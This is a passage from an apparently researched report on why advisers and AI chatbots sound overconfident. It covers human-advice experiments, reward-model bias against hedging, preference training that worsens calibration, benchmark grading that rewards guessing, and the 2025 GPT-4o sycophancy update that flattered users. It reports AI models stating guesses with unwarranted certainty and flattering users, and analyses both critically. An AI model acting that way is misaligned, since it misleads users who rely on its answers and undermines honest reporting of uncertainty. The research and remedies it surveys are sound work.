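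Confident advisers stated an average confidence of 95%, and unsure ones 30%. Half of each kind were right about all of the first five photographs, and the other half were wrong about all five, by two to four bands. Participants learned the true weight after each of these photographs. Five more photographs followed without confidence levels or feedback, and participants then rated their adviser on six qualities, such as competence and reliability. The table gives the average ratings.

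| Adviser's confidence | Right five times | Wrong five times |
|---|---|---|
| About 95% | 4.00 | 2.23 |
| About 30% | 3.67 | 2.84 |

Confidence raised an accurate adviser's rating by 0.33 and lowered an inaccurate one's by 0.61. The confidence heuristic predicts that confidence should raise both ratings, so the result favours the calibration hypothesis.

It does not follow that a calibrated adviser would do best. Real advisers are right some of the time, and they may not know in advance which answers will be wrong. If the effect of confidence changed in a straight line between the two columns, which the study did not test, sounding 95% sure would pay for anyone who was right more than about 65% of the time. The same calculation with the ratings from the second study, where feedback was free, gives about 81%. An adviser with 85% accuracy could therefore gain by claiming 95%, even among people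 who saw every error. (The comparison is with an adviser who claims only 30%. One who honestly claimed 85% might do better still.)

Sah and colleagues also measured influence, defined as how far participants moved from their first guess towards the adviser's estimate, as a share of the distance between the two. Someone who first guesses 150 pounds, hears 170 and settles on 165 has moved 15 pounds out of 20, a score of 0.75. Accurate advisers scored 0.84 and inaccurate ones 0.54, and confidence made no significant difference. So participants moved about halfway towards advisers who had been wrong five times in a row, perhaps because they believed these advisers had seen better photographs.

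The errors were also unusually blatant. A calibrated adviser who was 95% confident each time would be wrong five times in a row about once in three million tries.

### When buyers have to pay to see them

The second study, with 377 people, varied how easily participants could learn whether the adviser was right. One group received this feedback free after every photograph, another never received it, and a third could buy it for one lottery ticket per photograph, half the most they could earn from each one. The table shows how far participants moved towards each kind of adviser.

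| Feedback on the adviser's accuracy | Influence of advisers at about 95% | Influence of advisers at about 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| For sale | 0.77 | 0.54 |

When feedback was free, accurate advisers had more influence, as in the first study, and confident and unsure advisers did not differ significantly in influence. In the other two groups, confident advisers had significantly more influence, and accuracy made no significant difference. Participants who got no feedback had no way to tell good advisers from bad. Those in the third group could buy feedback, but only 44% did so even once.

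Participants were less likely to buy feedback when the adviser was confident. At least one purchase was made by 53% of those with an unsure adviser and 35% of those with a confident one. On average, participants checked the unsure adviser on 32% of the photographs and the confident adviser on 13%. Among participants who never bought feedback, confident advisers had about twice the influence of unsure ones, with scores of 0.83 and 0.42. Among those who did buy it, the scores were 0.67 and 0.68. Participants chose whether to buy feedback, so buyers may have differed from the others in more than what they learned.

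Someone who takes an adviser's 95% confidence at face value can reasonably skip a check, as with the $20 check in the opening example. An overconfident adviser therefore discourages the checks that would expose the overconfidence. The calibration hypothesis describes what people do once they have evidence, but confidence also affects how much evidence they gather.

People's stated trust in an adviser was a poor guide to how much they relied on the advice. Participants who got no feedback gave confident, accurate advisers a credibility rating of 3.54, compared with 4.41 from those who knew the advisers had been right. Yet the two groups followed the advice about equally closely, with influence scores of 0.89 and 0.84. A company that asked users whether they trusted its assistant might likewise underestimate how often they act on its answers.

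The students in Price and Stone's experiments also received feedback, but they still preferred the overconfident adviser. Sah and colleagues suggest several reasons. The students apparently had no money at stake on accuracy, so they may have paid less attention to the outcomes. The overconfident adviser was also closer to the outcome more often. And the two advisers were only about 15 points apart, compared with 65 in the weight-guessing studies, so the students may not have noticed the overconfidence.

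For AI, the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy matters most. In the tests by Michael and colleagues, language models' confidence exceeded their accuracy by 9 points on average, which is closer to Price and Stone's adviser than to one who is 95% sure and always wrong. Small gaps take a long time to detect. Suppose an assistant claims 90% confidence and is right 75% of the time. A user who checked every answer would need a little over 30 answers, on average, before the evidence favoured 75% accuracy over 90% by 20 to 1. A user who checked only 13% of answers, as participants did with confident advisers, would need about 250.

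### Confidence in words and in manner

In face-to-face groups, people often show confidence without stating it, by speaking first, speaking loudly and deferring little to others. Cameron Anderson and colleagues proposed in 2012 that overconfidence persists because groups see people who overrate themselves as competent and give them higher status. In three studies, Kennedy, Anderson and Moore found in 2013 that overconfident people had higher status at first, and that they ranked no lower than people who had judged themselves accurately even after the group received clear information about their actual performance.

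This conflicts with the eyewitness results. Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019) argue in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* that the results differ because people expressed their confidence in different ways. The eyewitnesses stated theirs in words, whereas people in the status studies mostly conveyed it through posture and tone of voice.

In the first experiment, 444 online participants chose between two men, one confident and one cautious, as a partner for a task that involved reading emotions from photographs of faces. Both men had supposedly completed a practice round. Half the participants read statements in which the confident man said he had done better than the vast majority of people and the cautious man said he had probably scored below average. The others watched half-minute videos in which the men gave only background information, such as where they were from. The confident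 man stretched his arms over the neighbouring chairs and spoke firmly, while the cautious man hunched forward, looked down and spoke softly. Participants then learned that both men had scored below average, and chose again.

The researchers repeated the experiment with 201 people and a harder task, guessing ages. The table shows how many participants chose the confident candidate.

| Experiment | How candidates showed confidence | Before learning the scores | After learning the scores |
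|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions | Written statement | 68% | 40% |
| Emotions | Posture and voice | 69% | 67% |
| Ages | Written statement | 59% | 36% |
| Ages | Posture and voice | 69% | 66% |

In the first experiment, expressing confidence in writing and showing it through manner won candidates about the same initial support, but only the written claims backfired. After a poor score, the average desirability as a partner of the man who had boasted in writing fell from 4.39 to 2.80 on a six-point scale, while the cautious candidate, who had predicted a poor score, stayed at 3.19. A version with female candidates and 311 participants produced a similar overall pattern.

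Tenney and colleagues attribute the difference to plausible deniability. A written claim to have beaten most people is false if the writer scored below average. But observers can't tell whether a loud voice means 70% or 95% confidence, or even whether the speaker is confident about the task at all. If the speaker then scores badly, an observer can reason that the speaker never claimed to have done well.

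The videos are an extreme case, because the men in them said nothing about the practice round. Viewers who kept choosing the relaxed man may have just liked him, rather than forgiven him for being overconfident. A later experiment in the series tested this by varying whether the confident manner was clearly tied to the candidate's performance. When it was, a confident manner also counted against candidates who did poorly. Confident body language therefore protected candidates only as long as nobody could connect it to a claim that might prove false.

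### Advisers who go on exaggerating

Even if customers punish overconfidence, it will decline only if advisers respond. Van Zant tested this with 216 people who predicted whether each of ten stocks would be above or below a reference price. Some worked in private. Others acted as advisers, and a partner saw their stated confidence and could pay to see the prediction. Advisers earned a ticket in a $50 raffle each time their partner paid.

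The partner was actually an algorithm, based on earlier participants' choices and tuned so that overconfidence would hurt advisers more than it helped them. In the first round, each extra point of confidence raised an adviser's odds of being hired by 5%. After that, an adviser's confidence in the previous prediction had no effect if the prediction was right, but if it was wrong, each extra point lowered the odds by 5%. An adviser who had been wrong at 90% confidence therefore had about a fifth of the odds of being hired next that they would have had after being wrong at 60%.

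Advisers were nevertheless more overconfident than people working in private, and still were in the tenth round. Only people working in private became less overconfident after an error, although the difference between the two groups' reactions was not quite statistically significant. Advisers' extra overconfidence was modest, at about a third of a standard deviation. Across both groups, average confidence was 81% and accuracy was 53%, so most of the overconfidence existed without an audience.

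In a second experiment, 362 people made the same predictions twice, first as advisers and then in private, where a version of the Brier score rewarded honesty. They claimed more confidence as advisers, but only when the wording drew attention to their own ability ("a chance that I can accurately tell you" whether the stock would be above the price). When they gave a probability for the stock itself, their public and private confidence did not differ significantly. The gap under the first wording is evidence that the advisers exaggerated deliberately, since self-deception should have raised their private answers too. Van Zant's further studies also suggest that the motive was self-promotion rather than a sincere wish to help.

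The advisers may not have had a fair chance to learn that overconfidence was hurting them, because they had only ten rounds and the algorithm's choices were noisy enough to hide much of the penalty. Advisers who happened to receive fairly strong signals of the penalty still exaggerated, but only 16 saw the strongest signals, too few to show whether clearer feedback would have worked. An AI company can learn much more easily whether users punish or reward overconfidence, because it can compare two versions of an assistant across thousands of conversations and measure which one keeps more users.

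### Customers who distrust certainty

Not every customer uses the confidence heuristic. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, used the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong, to measure how reflective people were. People with low scores took high confidence as a sign of expertise. Those with high scores tended to take it as a sign of incompetence and saw more expertise in moderately confident forecasters, unless the situation suggested that near-certainty was possible. These effects appeared with financial advice, product performance and sports results.

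Price and Stone's older study points the other way. In its third experiment, students with a greater "need for cognition" (roughly, a taste for thinking hard) were more drawn to the overconfident adviser. Both findings can be true, because a person may enjoy thinking without being good at doubting a first impression. But together they make it risky to assume that well-educated or thoughtful users will discourage overconfidence in AI assistants.

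Palmeira and Heath also found that forecasters seemed more expert when their confidence varied from one prediction to the next. An adviser could even seem more expert with lower average confidence, if that confidence varied more. This favours calibrated advisers, because their confidence varies with the difficulty of the question. An assistant that sounds equally sure of everything lacks this advantage. But an adviser can easily fake variation, and a customer who never checks the answers can't tell whether the confident ones are more often right.

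How an adviser admits doubt also matters. *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) reports 11 studies in which 4,806 participants rated advice or chose between advisers. Participants preferred confident advisers to those who said they were "not sure", but did not mark advisers down for giving a range of outcomes or a numerical probability, or for saying that one event was "more likely" than another. Most chose advisers who included some uncertainty over those who offered certainty, according to Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*. However, participants disliked it when an otherwise confident adviser added "probably". Gaertig and Simmons (2023) later found that people were generally more inclined to adopt an adviser's numerical forecast over their own when it came with a confidence interval, a range likely to contain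 the true value.

These results separate confidence in oneself from certainty about the world. An adviser who says "there is a 70% chance of rain" may sound well informed, while one who says "I'm not sure if it will rain" sounds ignorant, even if both hold the same belief. A company could make an assistant more honest about doubt without making it sound less competent, but the company might still lose customers to a rival whose assistant sounds more certain. Both of Price and Stone's advisers gave numerical probabilities, and the students preferred the one who gave higher numbers.

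### Where chatbot prose falls

In these experiments, overconfidence hurt advisers most when people could see errors, check the advice easily, and connect the confidence to a definite claim. Fluent, unhedged chatbot prose only partly meets these conditions.

Whether errors are visible depends mainly on the task. A programmer who asks for code learns quickly if it fails to run. Someone who asks whether a clause in a lease is enforceable may not find out for years, if ever. The effort needed to check an answer also varies by task, and people often ask a chatbot because they lack the knowledge to check the answer themselves. If they treat confident prose as Sah's participants treated confident advisers, they will also check confident answers less often than hesitant ones. Public accuracy records would reduce the effort, since each user would no longer have to discover the errors alone.

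Chatbots rarely say how confident they are in the facts they state. A sentence such as "The bridge opened in 1932" makes a firm claim that users can check. This makes it more like Tenney's written boasts than a relaxed posture, so an assistant should lose credibility when a user discovers that the date is wrong. However, the sentence doesn't say how sure the assistant was. Users can count its errors, but they can't show that it claimed 95% confidence and was right only 80% of the time. They might then punish inaccuracy in general without punishing overconfidence. A rival that attached a probability to each answer would be easier to hold to account, which gives companies a reason to leave probabilities out.

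In the eyewitness experiments, participants who caught a confident witness in one error came to doubt the witness's other memories. People who use an assistant for both code and leases might generalise in the same way, so that a failed program makes them more careful about its legal answers. But if they judge each subject separately, the assistant could lose credibility on code and keep it on leases, where its errors are much harder to find.

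## Human raters and the reward models trained on their choices

Buyers in the weight-guessing markets sometimes found out which advisers had been wrong. People who rate chatbot answers for a developer usually don't learn which answers were wrong, and the developer trains the chatbot on their choices before any user has relied on it. Errors discovered after release can only affect a later round of training.

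### What raters reward

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers rate chatbot answers from 1 to 5 and another group mark specific errors in them. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating more than any other error. Factual errors lowered it much less, probably because they take effort to find. A model that guesses can therefore earn better ratings than one that declines to answer.

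They then instructed the models to write either authoritatively or in "a cautious, defensive and uncertain way", without telling the crowdworkers. The researchers checked a sample of the answers themselves to estimate the true error rates. Crowdworkers missed some factual errors in every style, but they missed more in assertive answers and fewer in cautious ones. They also thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer. Cautious answers tended to be shorter, which left less to get wrong. Ratings of assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68, where 1 would be a perfect match, though this doesn't establish which influenced the other.

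Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for a similar preference in datasets used to train reward models. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the texts that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain" were also more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. Raters therefore favoured plain statements over both, but the differences are small. The hedged texts may also have been less accurate, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hedging.

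A reward model trained on these datasets favored plain statements much more strongly than the raters had. Zhou and colleagues used it to score responses to questions about capital cities, worded with different degrees of certainty. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. By the formula in the opening section, the gap of 5.89 points between plain and hedged statements implies that people would prefer the plain one 99.7% of the time. In the training data, raters had preferred plain texts only slightly more often. The test responses were short and artificial, so the gap may be larger than it would be for typical responses.

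### How training enlarges a slight preference

Even if a reward model matches raters' preferences exactly, training a chatbot on it can turn their slight preference for assured answers into a strong tendency to give them. Suppose raters choose the assured version of an otherwise identical answer 55% of the time. An accurate reward model then scores that version ln(55/45), or about 0.2 points, higher. Developers train the chatbot to raise its score, but they usually add a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point, with a setting called β controlling the penalty's strength.

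*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for the ideal result of such training. It multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(score/β), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If β is 0.1, a gap of 0.2 points multiplies the odds of the assured version by e², or about 7.4. A chatbot that initially chose the assured version half the time would then choose it 88% of the time. In the opening section's example of two competing assistants, the same 55% preference took ten generations to produce that shift. If β were 0.02, the chatbot would choose the assured version more than 99.9% of the time.

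Real training stops short of this ideal. It also can't favour hedged answers over unhedged ones, or the reverse, unless the chatbot produces both.

Zhou and colleagues found a change in this direction across versions of GPT-3 at different stages of training. The base version and a version trained on written examples hedged more often than they expressed certainty. The version trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback did the reverse.

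### Calibration before and after preference training

OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 became less well calibrated during this stage of training. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) still cites that report as evidence that such training can damage calibration even while it improves accuracy. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found that preference training also generally worsened the calibration of Llama-2-70B's token probabilities.

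Their explanation holds even if raters do not like a confident tone. If answer A is right on 70% of a set of questions and answer B on the other 30%, a model trained to predict text does best by giving A a probability of 70%, because its training uses a proper scoring rule. If the model is then trained with raters who always prefer the right answer, and earns 1 point for an answer they prefer and 0 otherwise, giving A with probability q earns an expected reward of 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q), which equals 0.3 + 0.4q. This is highest when q = 1, so training pushes the model towards always answering A. Doing so raises its accuracy from 58% to 70% but worsens its calibration, because its token probability for A is now 100% although A is right only 70% of the time.

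The comparison of base and tuned models by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues left open whether preference training or imitation of written examples worsens calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) helps answer this by comparing three versions of Mistral-7B. The base version and a version trained on written examples were better calibrated than a third version, which had also gone through direct preference optimization, a method that learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. The result points to preference training as the cause, but it comes from a single family of models. Earlier work that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite instead attributes the problem mainly to instruction tuning and machine-written training data.

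The damage to token probabilities does not fully carry over to the confidence a chatbot states. After preference training, stated confidence can be more accurate than token probabilities, though neither is reliable on every subject. Tian and colleagues estimated ChatGPT's internal confidence from how often it gave the same answer in ten attempts. On trivia questions, this estimate had a calibration error of 0.140, compared with 0.068 for the percentages ChatGPT stated when asked. On questions about common misconceptions, the stated percentages were still poorly calibrated, with an error of 0.389.

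Developers can also recover some of the lost calibration by consulting a base model. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) used the base model Gemma-3-12B to correct GPT-4o's confidence, which reduced the calibration error from 21% to 7%.

### Reward models that prefer confident errors

Preference training can also make a chatbot's wording more confident if the reward model scores confident wording higher. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested reward models on pairs of identical answers. They added a random confidence rating from 7 to 10 to one copy and a rating from 0 to 3 to the other. The reward models consistently scored the copy with the higher rating higher, whether people had originally chosen or rejected the answer.

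Leng and colleagues also trained chatbots against ordinary reward models. The chatbots' stated confidence became less calibrated, while their accuracy generally improved. When the researchers retrained the reward model beforehand to favour low confidence on worse answers, the chatbots ended up better calibrated. This is good evidence that the reward model's bias caused part of the overconfidence.

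*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured the bias against hedging in five reward models. Four were at or near the state of the art, including Skywork-Llama-8B, which led a public ranking of reward models. The fifth was DeBERTa, the older model that Zhou and colleagues had tested. For each question, the researchers wrote a correct answer and an incorrect one, each in a plain version that began "The answer is" and a hedged version that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is".

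They argue that a reward model able to do the task should rank the four versions in this order:

plain correct ≥ hedged correct ≥ hedged wrong ≥ plain wrong

Hedging makes a correct answer slightly less useful, but it warns the user when the answer is wrong. The table shows how often each reward model followed two parts of this ranking on a multiple-choice mathematics test. The last column gives the drop in each model's accuracy, in percentage points, when the correct answer was hedged, averaged over this test and three others.

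| Reward model | Preferred hedged wrong to plain wrong | Preferred hedged correct to plain wrong | Accuracy lost to the hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 26.7% | 32.0% | 9.4 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 1.8% | 25.4% | 30.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 3.3% | 47.1% | 23.1 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 5.6% | 35.1% | 22.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.7% | 26.5% | 27.1 |

Skywork-Llama-8B almost never scored a wrong answer higher with a warning than without one. In almost three quarters of cases, it scored a plainly stated wrong answer higher than a hedged correct one. The newer models penalised hedges more heavily than DeBERTa did, even though they are much better at telling good answers from bad.

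The bias was weaker on some other subjects. On PlausibleQA, a test of general knowledge, Skywork-Llama-8B scored hedged correct answers above plain wrong ones 66.8% of the time. On the same test, the AllenAI model scored the hedged version of a wrong answer above the plain version in 62.6% of cases, although Fein and colleagues describe all five models as favouring plain wrong answers.

A reward model that penalises hedges on correct and wrong answers alike rewards a chatbot for sounding sure even when it is purely guessing, because an unhedged answer scores higher whether it is right or wrong. Under the ranking that Fein and colleagues propose, hedging scores higher on average when the chatbot's chance of being right is low enough. For example, if a hedge lost 1 point on a correct answer and gained 3 points on a wrong one, the chatbot would do best to hedge whenever that chance was below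 75%.

### Removing the bias from a reward model

Fein and colleagues also tested a correction that doesn't require retraining the reward model. Before a reward model scores an answer, it represents the answer internally as a long list of numbers, h. The researchers averaged these lists over many hedged answers, did the same for the plain versions, and subtracted one average from the other. The result, scaled to length 1, is a direction, p, that separates hedged answers from plain ones. They then removed the part of each answer's list that lies along this direction:

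h_corrected = h − (p·h)p

Here p·h measures how far the answer lies along p. The model then scores h_corrected instead of h, so two answers that differ only along the hedging direction receive the same score. The correction therefore works well if the model represents hedging along a single direction, and less well if hedging is mixed with other information.

The next table gives results on the mathematics test after the correction. The last two columns show how often each model preferred a plain correct answer to a hedged one, split by whether the reward model had originally ranked the plain correct answer first.

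| Reward model | Preferred hedged wrong to plain wrong | Preferred hedged correct to plain wrong | Preferred plain correct to hedged correct: originally right | Preferred plain correct to hedged correct: originally wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 46.0% | 50.8% | 61.9% | 40.1% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 52.1% | 58.6% | 66.8% | 44.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 65.8% | 78.1% | 73.6% | 60.8% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 57.2% | 68.2% | 73.3% | 47.2% |
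| Skywork-Llama-8B | 60.2% | 68.1% | 59.9% | 50.8% |

After the correction, all five reward models scored hedged correct answers above plain wrong ones more than half the time. The penalty for hedging also depended more on whether the model could identify the correct answer. Before the correction, the four newer models scored the plain version of a correct answer above the hedged version at least 99% of the time on this test, whether or not they had ranked that answer first. Afterwards, all five scored the plain version higher more often on questions they had originally got right than on those they had got wrong.

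The correction also removed some of the legitimate preference for direct answers. Skywork-Llama-8B now preferred the hedged version of a correct answer about 40% of the time, even when it had originally identified that answer as correct. A chatbot trained with this reward model might hedge on things it knows, which would make its answers less helpful, and users would learn less from its hedges about which answers to check.

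Average accuracy on RewardBench2, which tests how well reward models rank answers, stayed at 70.1%. But training also depends on the size of the gaps between scores, and in one Skywork model the average gap between better and worse answers shrank from 20.2 points to 5.2. Lamparth and colleagues point out that halving every score has the same effect on training as doubling β. Training with a smaller gap therefore favours good answers less strongly, unless developers adjust β to compensate.

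A similar correction for stated confidence had mixed results. The researchers attached "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to correct answers and measured the correlation between the label each reward model scored highest and whether the model had ranked the answer first. The correction raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B, apparently because it removed useful information along with the bias. Removing only half of the component along each direction left Skywork-Llama-8B's correlation unchanged.

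The method failed to fix sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users. On MMLU, it reduced the AllenAI model's agreement with users' wrong suggestions from 50% to 36%. But on questions that the model would otherwise have got wrong, its agreement with correct suggestions also fell, from 83% to 37%. Fein and colleagues conclude that the model's representation of agreement overlaps with information it needs to judge answers.

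### When the bias reaches the chatbot

A biased reward model does not always produce a more confident chatbot. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small assistant, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, against Skywork-Llama-8B, the reward model with the 0.7% result. The assistant's stated confidence stayed at about 80%. It had already been trained as an assistant, so it may have hedged too rarely for the bias to have much effect. The confidence it stated when asked may also be only weakly related to how often it hedges in ordinary answers.

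Its confidence did rise when the researchers added a penalty for long answers. At the strongest setting, the average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170, and stated confidence rose from 80% to 84%. Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Lamparth and colleagues had expected something like this, because hedges add words and a length penalty discourages them. A developer who only wanted shorter answers could end up with a more overconfident assistant. Accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU did not change, so that test would not have revealed the problem.

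Developers' choice of training data may already have introduced a bias against long answers. Fein and colleagues found that the AllenAI model preferred a correct solution to a wrong one 81% of the time when the correct solution was concise, but only 56% when it was wordy. They attribute such results to developers' attempts to remove an earlier preference for long answers.

Correcting the bias against hedging could strengthen some other bias. Fein and colleagues tested that correction on reward models but did not use the corrected models to train a chatbot, so the correction's effect on a released assistant is unknown. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference training. None reported enough about other traits to rule out that the correction had strengthened another bias.

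### User approval and the GPT-4o update

Developers can also collect preferences from the public. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, after adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that guided its training. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that several changes together seem to have weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. User ratings probably made the problem worse because they sometimes favour agreeable answers. Since OpenAI made the changes at the same time, its account can't establish how much the ratings alone contributed.

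Users' approval also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI's standard tests gave good results, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and sided with the users. It finished rolling out the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April.

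The model's fault was flattery, and OpenAI did not report that it had also become more certain about facts. But the episode shows that user approval can favour a harmful trait in training and then make the resulting model look like an improvement. Approval could favour overconfidence in the same way on questions like the one about the lease, where a thumbs-up could be used in training long before the user discovered the mistake. OpenAI still considers this feedback often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

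OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This would help against overconfidence only if users eventually discovered the errors and connected them with the assistant. OpenAI later committed to blocking releases over problems such as hallucination and poor reliability, even when user tests look good, a safeguard that does not depend on users noticing the errors.

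OpenAI recognised the flattery within days, partly from users' feedback. Overconfidence would probably take longer to detect, since a single answer can reveal excessive praise but not poor calibration.

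## Benchmarks and rankings that reward guessing

Developers also use benchmark scores to choose between versions of a model. Benchmarks have answer keys, so graders can find errors immediately. But most benchmarks give zero points for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so guessing when unsure can raise a model's score but can't lower it.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this scoring is a main reason chatbots still state falsehoods with confidence. In this account, the first stage of training produces false statements, and the way developers grade models afterwards does too little to discourage them. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI. *Nature* published a revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

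### Why pretraining produces falsehoods

In this first stage, called pretraining, a model learns to predict text. It becomes very good at regular patterns such as spelling, but birthdays follow no pattern, so it can't work out one that its training text never mentions. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

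A model trained this way can do well on a birthday it hasn't learned by spreading its probability over all 365 dates, which accurately represents its uncertainty. But if it then writes a sentence stating the birthday, it has to pick one date, and the sentence looks just like one about a date it has learned.

Kalai and colleagues make this precise by comparing two tasks, producing true statements and recognising them. They turn the model into a judge that accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible false answers. They then imagine testing this judge on a mixture of statements, half of them valid and half of them errors picked at random. If the judge gets a share m of the mixture wrong, the share of errors in the model's own output is at least

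2m − |V|/|E| − δ

|V| is the number of acceptable answers. A birthday question has 364 wrong dates and two acceptable answers, the right date and "I don't know". If the judge is wrong 20% of the time, at least 39% minus δ of the model's answers are false.

The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the statements the judge accepts and the total probability that the training text gives them. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero. A model that answered "I don't know" to everything would make no errors, but it would imitate the text badly and have a large δ. Kalai and colleagues call a small δ a weak form of calibration, and write that well-behaved models should be "poorly calibrated" in this sense. They don't mean that a model's stated confidence should differ from its accuracy.

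For facts that follow no pattern, a pretrained model's minimum error rate is roughly the share of training examples whose fact appears only once. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The idea comes from Alan Turing, who estimated the chance of meeting something new from the share of things seen only once. If many birthdays appear only once in the training text, many others are probably missing from it. The exact theorem subtracts some corrections from this minimum. The largest is about 12 percentage points for a million training examples and half a point for a billion.

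Language models also make errors for reasons other than missing facts. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", probably because language models process text as tokens, not letters. Models have often invented book and article references, even though real ones tend to appear many times in training text. Other errors come from false statements in the training text.

A model can still avoid hallucination by declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that answers questions using a database and a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. Later training could therefore teach a model to abstain, if developers had a reason to do so.

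### Why right-or-wrong grading keeps them

When only right answers score, guessing beats abstaining even for a birthday, where the chance of being right may be 1 in 365.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks from four public leaderboards. Nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". These nine included the multiple-choice tests GPQA and MMLU-Pro, the programming test SWE-bench, and a set of very hard questions called Humanity's Last Exam. The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real users from 1 to 10. Even there, "I don't know" might earn 3 or 4 because it doesn't help the user, while a fair answer containing hallucinations could earn 5 or 6. Several of the ten also use language models to grade answers, and these models sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct.

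This grading explains why models answer when they should abstain, but it doesn't fully explain why they sound sure. If the grader accepts hedged answers, a model that writes "I'm guessing, but perhaps 7 March" can earn the same mark for a lucky guess as one that writes "7 March". The rest could come from preference training, where reward models' bias against hedging would teach a model to state its guesses without qualification.

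Kalai and colleagues point out that developers in effect optimise benchmark scores throughout their work, including when they choose data and algorithms. This establishes an incentive to favour models that guess, but the paper doesn't show that any developer rejected a more honest model because of its score. Finding out how far developers follow the incentive requires examining the models they have released.

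### A price for wrong answers

Their remedy is to state a confidence target, t, in the instructions for each question. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. For an answer with a probability p of being right, the expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is above t. With a target of 75%, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The 2025 paper has a misprint here, giving 2.)

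A hypothetical model can answer 60 of 100 questions and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the other 40 correctly. If it guesses, it gets 4 more right and 36 wrong on average. Under plain grading it scores 64, compared with 60 if it abstains. With a target of 75%, each error loses 3 points, so guessing scores −44 while abstaining still scores 60.

| Confidence target | Cost of a wrong answer | Score if it guesses | Score if it abstains |
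|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 64 | 60 |
| 50% | 1 | 28 | 60 |
| 75% | 3 | −44 | 60 |
| 90% | 9 | −260 | 60 |

Even a small penalty for wrong answers would change the better strategy from guessing to abstaining. At a 10% success rate, guessing lowers the expected score once the penalty exceeds a ninth of a point.

The right penalty depends on how much an error would harm the user. In the opening example, checking was worthwhile once the chance of error exceeded 10%, so the target would be 90%. Someone brainstorming names for a pet would want a much lower target. Kalai and colleagues argue that stating the target matters because targets vary in this way and the question alone doesn't show how cautious the examiner wants the model to be.

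The *Nature* version recommends an equivalent scheme that is easier to explain. A right answer earns 1 point, an error earns 0, and an abstention earns t, the target expressed as a fraction. With a target of 75%, the guesser in the example scores 64 and the abstainer scores 90.

Confidence targets reveal less than the Brier score. They show only whether a model was more confident than the target, unless researchers repeat the test with several targets. But they are easy to add to existing benchmarks. Kalai and colleagues want to change those benchmarks directly because they doubt that a few separate hallucination tests could outweigh all the tests that reward guessing.

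### Honesty that lowers the score

The *Nature* version tested whether plain grading would discourage developers from adopting a simple fix for hallucination. A model answered each of 4,326 factual questions from the SimpleQA test twice, then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. The table shows the share of right and wrong answers with and without this consistency check, calculated from the published scores and accurate to about a percentage point.

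| Model | Right | Wrong | Unanswered | Right with check | Wrong with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% |

The check cut GPT-5's wrong answers by 30 points and its right answers by 7 points. Most users would probably accept that trade, but GPT-5 would have fallen on a leaderboard that counts right answers.

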